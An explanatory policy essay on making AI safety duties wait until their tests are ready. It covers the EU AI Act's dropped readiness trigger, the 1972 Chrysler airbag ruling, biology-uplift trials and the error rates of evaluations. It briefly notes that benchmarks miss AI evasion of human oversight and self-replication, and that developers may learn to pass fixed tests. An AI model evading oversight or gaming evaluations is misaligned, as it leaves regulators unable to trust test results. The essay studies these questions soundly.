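# Making AI safety duties take effect only when the tests behind them are ready

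## What it means for a duty to wait for measurement

Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. Because these tests are new and often crude, some lawmakers and companies propose that a binding duty should begin only when the tools for measuring compliance are good enough. A readiness trigger is a provision that starts the duty once a named body finds the tools adequate. The usual alternative is a fixed date, written into the law, on which the duty begins whether or not the tools are ready.

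To enforce a duty not to release a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon, a regulator has to know what counts as serious help, and help to whom. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, gives an illustrative example. The person seeking help has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The help is serious if it gives that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

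The most direct test of whether a given model crosses that line would be to recruit people who fit the description, give some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and count the successes in each group. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would mean releasing a weapon, so evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or does under attack) rely on substitutes. Evaluators can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of the model to learn where advice helps most. Most often, at least when the primer appeared, they just asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. The easier a substitute is to run, the more a regulator has to assume about how its results relate to making a weapon.

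The duty also covers the model as the public gets it, with its safeguards on. So the regulator needs a second test to measure whether a determined user can get past the safeguards. The common method is red teaming, in which testers try to break them and approve them only if they can't.

### Ways to time a duty

The simplest arrangement is for a duty to take effect on a fixed date that does not depend on measurement. For example, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020), on drinking water, lowers the limit for lead from 10 to 5 micrograms per litre by 12 January 2036 at the latest.

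A few rows further down, the same table contains a readiness trigger for PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals. The directive caps their total at 0.5 micrograms per litre, but the cap applies only once technical guidelines for monitoring that total exist. The European Union gave the European Commission, its executive, until 12 January 2024 to establish the guidelines, including methods of analysis, detection limits and frequency of sampling. Another article required member states to meet the value by 12 January 2026, but as the cap is worded, it could not take effect without the guidelines, even after that date. Without a deadline like the Commission's, a readiness trigger makes the duty depend on work that nobody is obliged to finish.

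A legislature can prevent an endless wait by setting a long-stop date. The duty then takes effect on that date, or earlier if the trigger is met first. The Commission used this design in its November 2025 proposal to amend the EU AI Act, which the Council of the EU published. Lawmakers later chose fixed dates instead in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

A law can also start the duty at once and let its content change as tests improve. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A company must therefore use the best test available, even if it is crude, and switch when a better one appears. The drawback is that a company cannot tell from the law's text what it must currently do, and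 in a dispute someone has to establish what the state of the art was at the time.

### Whether the instrument works and whether the danger is present

A readiness trigger depends on whether the test behind a duty is ready to use. People easily confuse it with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability in a model that calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds are the core of if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment primer defines as promises that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay release or development if necessary to ensure this. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published frameworks along these lines by 2024.

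Waiting for evidence of danger also differs from waiting for a test that can measure it. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay against the California bill SB 1047, predicted that evidence of dangerous models, if it emerged, would drive the federal government to act. If a perfect test existed and found every current model harmless, a legislature waiting for evidence of danger would still do nothing, but a readiness trigger would already have put the duty into effect.

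The two questions are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrument good** | A readiness trigger fires, the test identifies the model, and the safeguards become compulsory. | The duty is in force but costs little beyond testing: models pass and developers release them. |
| **Instrument poor** | The hard case. A readiness trigger keeps the duty switched off while the harm is possible, and nobody can reliably see that a model has crossed a capability threshold. | Waiting loses no safety. A duty that starts now costs money and may hold back harmless models. |

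Until a test for a danger is ready, a regulator cannot use it to tell whether the danger is present. If a safety duty depends only on the test being ready, the regulator acts in the meantime as if the danger were absent, whereas a rule that requires strong safeguards until someone proves them unnecessary has it act as if the danger were present. Much of the disagreement over timing is about whether people would rather risk leaving a real danger unaddressed or requiring safeguards that aren't needed.

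In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) proposes designing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could show that. Karnofsky would therefore assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and accept burdensome safeguards.

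He also observes that most evaluations set tasks much easier than the dangerous one. This works for weak models, since a model that fails the easy task will presumably fail the hard one. Once a model passes, though, the result shows neither that it is safe nor that it is dangerous. A readiness trigger that fires once, when a test is found adequate, doesn't account for the test becoming inadequate as models improve.

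### What makes a test good or poor

A test is valid to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures, and reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated or run in another laboratory. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes the two by type of error, with systematic error reducing validity and random error reducing reliability.

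Reliability is easier to check than validity because it only takes repeating the test. Validity needs an argument about what the score means for its intended use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for showing validity for the particular claim at issue, and warns that several indicators can agree merely because they share a bias. Tests also need to cover the relevant dangers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter under the EU AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 percent concerned models' tendency to make things up. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so a regulator who ran all of these tests would learn nothing about those dangers.

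Two trials from 2026 show how much the choice of substitute matters for the bioweapon duty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a screen, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

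These results are compatible because one trial scored answers and the other scored laboratory work, which is closer to what the duty is about. But so few people finished the laboratory tasks that the trial had little statistical power. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62. A regulator who saw only the result for answers would probably raise an alarm, while one who saw only the headline laboratory result probably would not, even though the data were consistent with a considerable effect. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so neither figure describes the models of late 2026.

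A test that enforces a duty can raise a false alarm, which flags a harmless model, or miss a dangerous one. If 10 of 200 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest will catch 8, miss 2, and flag 19 harmless models. Fewer than a third of its alarms will be correct. A stricter pass mark would reduce the misses but add false alarms. Whether this test is "ready" depends on how the harm of 19 needless delays compares with the harm of two dangerous releases, which no laboratory can determine. If a law leaves "adequate" undefined, whoever makes the finding that the test is adequate also makes that judgment.

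Misses also have a cause specific to AI. An evaluation records only what a model did with the evaluators' prompts, tools and effort. Someone else might get more out of the model by writing better prompts, training it further or connecting it to more software. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices' results understated the help the models could give. Measured ability is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, unless the model has memorised similar problems from its training data, in which case its score overstates its ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer says it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A duty that waited for a test that could prove a model harmless might therefore never take effect. The primer suggests a buffer, with safeguards required when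 tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

### A working test and a published standard

Measurement science and technical standards can each be late, and lawmakers often treat them as one thing. Measurement science is knowledge of how to test for something and how far to trust the result. A technical standard or an official guideline is a document that sets out which procedure is officially accepted. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, writing for the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), grouped the two together when she told the sponsor of SB 1047 that the "standards, benchmarks, and evaluations" behind the bill were significantly underdeveloped. The Commission's 2025 proposal looked for standards, common specifications and guidelines, which are all documents.

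A standards committee can agree on a poor test, and a laboratory can have a good one that no committee has adopted. Under Article 55, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with whatever obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the company may rely on a code of practice. A company that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. A missing standard therefore makes compliance harder to prove but still possible, whereas publishing a standard will not help if nobody knows how to detect the dangerous ability. If a duty takes effect only when a standard is published, it can start while the science is still poor or be delayed after the science is good enough.

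### The same weakness, used in both directions

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), Karnofsky observed that people draw opposite conclusions from the immaturity of the field. Some want AI development to wait until risk management can give high assurance. Others want regulation to wait while development continues without restrictions. In her letter, Lofgren supported AI governance in general but favored delaying regulation in the case of SB 1047, asking the California legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

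Karnofsky finds both kinds of waiting unattractive, because mature risk management could take decades, as it has in other industries. He adds that well-grounded answers about AI and weapons may be out of reach until models that clearly pose the risk exist. This is more awkward for readiness triggers, because the tests might then be ready only after the danger has arrived. He prefers that companies adopt imperfect practices early and revise them often, though he grants that governments cannot revise laws so easily, since each change is a new political fight. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant because his advice lets development continue.

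There are four main positions on when a duty should begin. Some argue that it should wait until the tests work, since a bad test burdens harmless models and gives false comfort about dangerous ones. Supporters of fixed dates reply that a deadline gets the tests built, and that companies can plan around a date but not around an official's future finding that the tests are ready. Others would begin now with duties that need no mature test, such as disclosing information or following a specified practice. A fourth group would make the duties stricter while the tests are weak, so that the burden of uncertainty falls on developers who cannot show that their models are safe.

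## How the European Union tried and dropped a readiness trigger, 2025–2026

The European Commission tried to write a readiness trigger into the part of the EU AI Act that covers two kinds of "high-risk" AI systems. The first kind has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The second kind is tied to the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system falls under Annex I if, for instance, it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under one of those laws.

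Recital 37 of the European Union's 2026 amending law lists the risks at issue with these systems as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give lawmakers' reasons for it.) Most of the systems are very different from the frontier models that might help someone make a weapon. Companies that provide high-risk systems must, among other things, check their data, document the system, allow for human oversight and make the system robust. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

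The Act sets out the duties in general terms. It does not specify how many errors a CV filter may make or how a bank should test a credit model for bias. Companies look to harmonised standards for such details and for the presumption of compliance that comes with them.

Standards can also determine who checks a product. Some product-safety laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards for every relevant requirement. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that contained the trigger, a manufacturer whose product includes high-risk AI could do this only if it had also followed harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission adopts itself) covering all the AI requirements. Otherwise, it would need an outside assessor, and member states were also late in designating assessors.

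### The late standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records what followed. The organisations missed the first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which the organisations also missed. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

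A quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work. A committee can finish one without settling how to measure bias or robustness, so its publication is weak evidence that the harder technical questions are close to an answer.

The Commission was late with its own documents too. It had until 2 February 2026 to give companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Denmark noted the missed deadline in *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), the Council of the European Union's compilation of remarks from 21 member states.

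The EU delayed only some of the Act's duties because of missing standards. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, although the Commission had still not requested standards for them as of October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Providers can use a code of practice in the meantime, but it carries no presumption of compliance. One likely reason is that few companies make such models, whereas the high-risk rules apply to many small firms and public bodies that are less able to work out compliance for themselves.

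### How the trigger would have worked

The European Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. In recital 22, it argued that delays in issuing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities would raise costs so much that the August 2026 start date for the high-risk rules was no longer justified. It therefore proposed to link the start of those rules to the availability of support for compliance.

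The mechanism was in a new point (d) of Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates. The Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". The high-risk rules in Chapter III would apply to Annex III systems 6 months later and to Annex I systems 12 months later. Even if the Commission had adopted no decision, or the waiting period had not ended, the rules would apply on the long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

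If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, a company selling CV-screening software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, because the six months would have ended before the long-stop date. A company selling a medical device with an AI safety component would have had until 1 March 2028. If the Commission had decided on 1 July 2027, the six months would have ended in January 2028, after the long-stop date, so the CV-screening company would have had to comply from that date instead.

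| | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposal, decision on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Proposal, decision on 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Proposal, no decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A decision would have changed the start date for Annex III systems only if it came before 2 June 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and a decision that day would have started the Annex III rules on 27 January 2027. The trigger could therefore have moved the start of the rules by at most about ten months for Annex III systems and about a year for Annex I systems, which made it a mild version of a readiness trigger.

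### What the text left open

The proposal did not define "adequate". Recital 22 said only that the supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, so the wording did not require all three, or even standards. The Commission could have published guidelines, declared them adequate and started the countdown to the duties while CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards. It could also have waited until every standard was finished. To predict the date, a company would have had to guess which the Commission would do.

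The article also set no deadline for the Commission to consider the question and did not require it to consult anyone. It provided for a single finding on Chapter III as a whole, although some parts would be ready before others. In October 2026, for example, the only standard was the one for quality management. The Commission would also have been judging, in part, whether its own guidelines were adequate.

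Germany raised two of these gaps in the comments that the Council of the European Union compiled. It asked for the criteria for assessing adequacy. It also wanted a stronger role for member states and the AI Board, where their representatives sit, because national authorities would have to enforce most of the rules.

The choice of starting date had effects that outlasted the delay, because of an exemption for older products. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start, they apply to that system only once its design changes significantly. The European Union kept this exemption in the final law and explained in recital 39 that once a company has lawfully sold a single unit before the starting date, it can go on selling the same type and model with no added obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by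 2 August 2030 in any case. Spain wanted that deadline for all older high-risk systems, arguing that they would otherwise escape effective oversight. Each month of postponement let more systems qualify for an exemption that, outside public authorities, has no end date. Under the trigger, nobody would have known the cut-off until the Commission adopted its decision or the long-stop date came close.

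### The missing impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the proposal because, it said, the amendments were technical and there were no policy options an assessment "could meaningfully" test and compare. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, contrasted this with the Commission's own rules, which call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between alternative policy options.

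Within four months, governments and trade groups had proposed several alternatives on timing, including longer and shorter fixed delays and delaying only the penalties.

The Commission did estimate savings. Niestadt reports that changing the timeline for the high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, and the Commission's proposal put the savings from the whole package at roughly €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Both ranges are €136 million wide, so uncertainty about the timing change seems to account for the entire spread in the total. An impact assessment would have had to weigh the savings against the effects on people whom unregulated systems turn down for a job or a loan before the rules apply, and it might have shown whether a trigger was better than a date.

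### Who wanted what

Business groups agreed on a delay but disagreed about the trigger, according to the positions Niestadt collected. SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized firms, thought it necessary to link the starting dates to the availability of standards and official guidance. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, also supported the link.

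Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, wanted the rules to start one year after the harmonised standards were in place. This would have been a much stronger trigger than the Commission's, because guidelines could not have satisfied it. Most standards were unfinished in October 2026, so the rules would have started in late 2027 at the earliest, and later if the standards were delayed again.

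CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, preferred fixed dates and proposed the same two that the Commission had chosen as long-stops. The difference between its position and SMEunited's probably reflects company size. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act without a standard, and gains more from knowing the date, while a small one may be unable to start until someone tells it what to do. But not all small firms asked for a change in the law. In the Commission's call for evidence, they asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance instead.

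BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay itself. NGOs and members of the public who answered the call for evidence also disagreed that the timeline needed to change.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) worried about postponing core protections while AI was changing so fast. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timeline for some duties, such as transparency, and to minimise delay for the rest. They also questioned whether a movable deadline undermines legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. A short fixed extension would have partly met their concerns about both delay and legal certainty, while the trigger addressed neither very well.

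### The switch to fixed dates

In the Council, where national governments negotiate, the presidency had removed the trigger from the draft and made the two long-stop dates fixed dates by the time governments sent in their comments in late February 2026.

Germany agreed that timely standards were indispensable and that the Commission's idea went in the right direction in principle. But it thought the trigger "risks adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty" and preferred a fixed 12-month extension for both kinds of system. That would have started the Annex III rules in August 2027, four months earlier than under the presidency's draft. Estonia, Ireland, Denmark and Sweden also backed fixed dates, and Ireland called them essential for legal certainty.

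A trigger is meant to give companies time between getting the guidance and having to comply, but a fixed date can arrive when the guidance is a week old or still missing. Denmark saw this problem and asked to have the guidelines on high-risk classification at least six months before the rules start. This would have set a deadline for the Commission without changing the date for companies.

Austria would have kept the original date and delayed only the penalties. Authorities could then have given guidance and asked companies to correct problems without fining them. The EU had already done something similar with general-purpose models, where the duties began a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. Austria's approach would have addressed the unfairness of punishing companies for breaching unclear requirements, without suspending the requirements. It would have done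 less about the cost of compliance, since companies would still have had to spend money on meeting requirements that a later standard might interpret differently.

According to Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Five days later, the Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties adopted a report that took the same approach. The negotiators kept this approach in their May compromise (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

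The Parliament adopted its position on the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to the authoritative text in the Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from the day of the vote, confirms the Parliament's date and gives the result as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Parliamentary Research Service instead gives 29 May for both institutions. Their presidents signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would otherwise have begun.

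Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 40, repeating almost word for word the Commission's diagnosis that standards, guidance and national authorities were late and that the original date would raise costs unjustifiably. The Commission had proposed a trigger, but lawmakers set dates instead and did not explain in the recital why they dropped the trigger. The European Parliament said in its press release that the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. Lawmakers added in the recital that, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays", the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", a looser deadline than Denmark's six months. Recitals do not bind as articles do, and the Commission can request standards but cannot write them for the standards bodies.

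The articles include some of the Commission's deadlines. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the high-risk rules fit with the product-safety laws by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I date. The final text also postpones the dates for companies but not the Commission's deadline for the guidelines on classification, which are already overdue.

Lawmakers turned the long-stop dates into fixed dates, which kept the longest possible delay exactly as the Commission had proposed it. Companies and authorities now knew the date, but the duties could no longer start earlier. Losing that chance mattered little if the Commission was unlikely to find the support adequate before June 2027, but it mattered more if good guidelines could have been ready by the end of 2026.

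### A duty that governments were less willing to delay

The same package covered the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that platforms and fact-checkers can detect them. The guidance for this duty was also late, and the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply, six months after the duty's original start.

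Austria, Belgium, Greece, Poland and Spain opposed this in their comments. Belgium acknowledged that marking was technically difficult without guidelines, but thought deepfakes made it too risky to wait. Poland called the issue a red line and offered a compromise of a three-month grace period, with penalties to follow. The final law shortened the Commission's six-month grace period to four months, ending on 2 December 2026.

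Sweden strongly supported the new dates for high-risk systems but did not join this group, and Austria already opposed postponing the high-risk rules, so the comments do not show the same governments applying two different standards. However, fewer governments accepted a missing guideline as a reason for delay when they could already see the harm.

### What would have counted as ready

The Commission never used the trigger, so the episode offers no evidence of how well a regulator can judge readiness. Nobody knows whether the Commission would have accepted guidelines alone, waited for the standards, or let the long-stop dates arrive. The episode does offer some evidence of what lawmakers will accept. They agreed with the Commission that the support was not ready but still preferred a fixed date, partly because the text gave them no way to predict the Commission's finding. A trigger with published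 criteria, an independent assessor and a review schedule would have met some of Germany's objections, though Germany preferred fixed dates anyway.

The episode is also limited as evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. The Commission would have checked whether documents were available, and many of the duties those documents supported, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, need no advanced measurement. Even where measurement matters, as with accuracy or bias, an evaluator can usually compare a system's output with real cases. A bank, for example, can check which borrowers repaid their loans, though not whether rejected applicants would have. The bioweapon duty has no such record to check against, so a regulator would have to judge the science as well as whether the documents were available.

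The fixed dates also have a weakness, because the legislature can change them. Lawmakers had already postponed the original fixed date by sixteen months for Annex III systems when the standards failed to appear. Finland had warned that adding other matters to the package, such as new prohibitions, would delay its adoption until closer to August 2026 and leave companies uncertain. In practice, the start of the rules did depend on readiness, but the legislature judged that readiness late and by amending the Act.

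Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, criticised the result in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She argued that the changes to the rules were more cosmetic than real, and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". BEUC objected to the delay itself because it wanted the rules sooner. If the standards are late again, neither will get what they want. As of October 2026, one standard has been published and about thirteen months remain before the Annex III rules are due to start. Lawmakers may again have to choose between starting those rules without the remaining standards and amending the Act a second time.

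## The case for waiting until tests work

When EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, they accepted that companies should not have to comply before they can find out what compliance involves. People who want safety duties to wait for working tests apply the same reasoning to cases where the science behind the tests is missing.

Support for the EU's trigger came mostly from business groups that wanted standards first. On frontier AI, Lofgren's letter opposed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that evaluations were immature. An essay from the same debate in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, argued that it was "premature to enshrine particular if-then commitments in law", because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger. But the essay also called for an immediate legal framework requiring companies to write and keep their own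 commitments. Neither Lofgren nor the essay proposed delaying every duty until someone finds the tests ready. An American court went further in a 1972 case about cars.

### Even enforcement and fair notice

Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and a law requires strong safeguards for any model that an evaluation finds dangerous. One company's evaluators test its model for months and find the dangerous ability. The other company's evaluators spend a week and miss it, so only the careful company has to pay for safeguards. The regulator could run its own test, but if results vary between laboratories, neither company can know before release whether it complies. Engineers trying to remove the ability can't tell whether they have succeeded, either.

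The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced a similar problem in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, by August 1975. In practice, this meant airbags. Only 20 to 30 percent of people used their lap belts at the time. To check compliance, the agency would crash cars carrying instrumented dummies, with one test being a head-on crash into a barrier at 30 miles per hour. The dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity, except for very brief peaks.

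The carmakers argued that the dummy did not give repeatable results, and the court agreed. The specification allowed a very stiff or very flexible neck, which changed the forces on the head, and left too much freedom in how manufacturers built the head and chest. A car could pass with one dummy and fail with another, even though both met the specification. NHTSA promised to disregard a failure in its own tests if it concluded that differences between the dummies had caused it. The court called this promise "illusory" because compliance would depend on an official's judgment.

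The statute required safety standards to be "objective". The court took this to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not human opinion. It upheld the decision to require passive restraints and agreed that the government could force companies to develop new safety devices, but held that it could not make them develop the test for a device at the same time. The court ordered NHTSA to write an objective specification and to delay the requirement until "a reasonable time" afterwards. In effect, the court made the requirement depend on a test being ready and set no final deadline.

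This standard would fit AI badly. The court asked only whether the dummy gave consistent readings, and it expressly left open whether the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to people. A computer-scored biology quiz could meet the standard even if its scores revealed little about weapons, while red teaming would probably fail because it depends on the testers' skill and judgment. Judge Miller, who dissented in part, pointed out that the car rule's rollover test would also fail the majority's definition, because someone would check by eye whether the dummy stayed inside the car.

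### What happened to the airbag

Miller warned that the ruling would "postpone indefinitely" a device likely to save lives. He thought carmakers could help develop the test, and NHTSA only had to publish the full specification a reasonable time before the requirement began.

NHTSA fixed the dummy quickly. Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar told a senator in a 1973 letter that this work had become the agency's principal focus in this area. The new specification, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*49 C.F.R. Part 572*), dates from 1 August 1973, about eight months after the ruling and two years before the original deadline for passive restraints. The ruling also changed how the agency chooses its dummies. According to *The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, NHTSA now takes several copies of each new dummy apart, checks them against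 the drawings and tests them repeatedly before adopting the design. This is good evidence for waiting when the defect is narrow and a capable agency has a reason to fix it.

Even so, airbags did not become compulsory for another 25 years. In the meantime, carmakers could fit an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. The Supreme Court recounted what followed in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). The government moved the date for passive restraints to August 1976. Later that year, a new Transportation Secretary suspended the requirement because he expected public resistance, although he found the technology feasible. His successor restored it in 1977, to start in model year 1982. The next administration rescinded it in 1981,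 arguing that carmakers planned to meet it with automatic belts that people could detach.

The Supreme Court held that the government had not adequately explained why it rescinded the passive-restraint rule. A new version followed in 1984, after what the Justice Department described as nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. According to CBS News' *Almanac* (2019), all new cars and light trucks had to have front airbags from 1 September 1998. NHTSA had estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

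Scholars dispute how much of this delay the court's ruling caused. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), argue that the ruling left the interlock in force, which led to the backlash in Congress. They also argue that NHTSA's defeats in court, six in its first ten cases over safety rules, helped push the agency away from ambitious rules. Coglianese, another legal scholar, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that budgets and falling public support were more plausible explanations. It is also uncertain whether the ruling was to blame for the interlock, because carmakers had asked for that option and many would probably have chosen it anyway.

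Most of the delay came after NHTSA had fixed the crash-test dummy, so the case is weak evidence that waiting for a test delays a rule by decades. But the ruling had removed the deadline for passive restraints, and fixing the dummy did not by itself bring the requirement into force.

### False alarms and false assurance

A test can give consistent results and still be wrong too often to justify blocking a model. Scaled up to 1,000 models, the earlier example of a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones looks like this:

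| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Safe** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only about 30 percent of the flags are right, so if a flag blocks a release, most of the blocked models are harmless.

Blocking the flagged models can still be worth it. Let *H* be the harm averted by blocking a dangerous model and *C* the harm caused by blocking a safe one. Blocking every flagged model averts 40*H* and causes 95*C*, so it does more good than harm if *H* is more than about 2.4 times *C* (95/40). If the danger is a biological weapon and blocking a safe model delays a product launch by some months, *H* is probably far more than 2.4 times *C*.

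The same calculation shows when a regulator should trust a clean result. Blocking the 865 cleared models as well would avert another 10*H* and cost 855*C*, which is worth it only if *H* is more than 85.5 times *C*. If *H* is between 2.4 and 85.5 times *C*, the regulator should follow the test. If *H* is higher than that, the regulator should block every model whatever its result.

Supporters of waiting can fairly answer that nobody knows the error rates of an immature test. If this test actually caught 40 percent of dangerous models and cleared 70 percent of safe ones, it would flag 20 dangerous models and 285 safe ones, and the break-even ratio would rise from 2.4 to about 14. If the original error rates were right but only 5 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the ratio would be about 25. A regulator who can't tell which of these situations applies has little basis for blocking a particular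 company's model, unless the possible harm is large enough to justify blocking it in all of them.

This is a reason to measure a test's error rates before attaching a serious consequence to a flag. It is a weaker reason to ignore the flag, since the regulator could order a second, more careful test. A safe model might then be delayed a few weeks instead of having its release cancelled, which lowers *C* and the harm needed to justify acting.

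The ten dangerous models that pass create a risk of false assurance, because people may relax other precautions once a model has passed. Without the test, developers might release all 50 dangerous models. In that case, the test makes the public worse off only if misplaced trust makes the ten more than five times as harmful, on average, as they would have been untested.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) cites research in which warnings on some fake headlines made people more likely to believe the fake headlines without warnings. An AI model that passes a government-approved test could get the same undeserved trust, especially if its certificate omits how many dangerous models the test misses.

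### Poor metrics and wasted money

A poor test can also be hard to remove once it is part of a rule. When NHTSA proposed its dummy specification in 1970, it admitted that the results might not be fully reproducible. It kept the specification in three later notices, through October 1971, because nothing more complete was available. The committee responsible for the specification said it was suitable only as a guide. NHTSA was sponsoring research on a replacement, but it gave up the old specification only after the carmakers sued.

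Companies also learn to pass a fixed test. Nemecek and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel engines, which passed the standard laboratory test for years before outside researchers measured their emissions on the road. The risk is greater for AI because next year's models may easily pass a test that is hard for this year's.

Letting the regulator change the test would reduce this risk, but it conflicts with the demand for fair notice because companies would be less certain which test they will face. Waiting for a test that will stay good for years would satisfy both demands, but AI may change too quickly for anyone to build one. A more realistic compromise is for the law to name a particular version of a test and give companies a set period to adapt when the regulator updates it.

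A poor test also gives companies little reason to improve safety. If a regulator cannot distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one, a company that pays for the strong one gets no more legal credit than a competitor that buys the cheapest version and writes a report describing it. Compliance budgets then go toward producing documents.

### Watermarking AI-generated content

Watermarking shows how a duty works without an agreed test. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that lets a detector identify the content later. It is one way to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. Providers' methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but the Act sets no minimum detection rate. The duty is now in force for both new and older systems.

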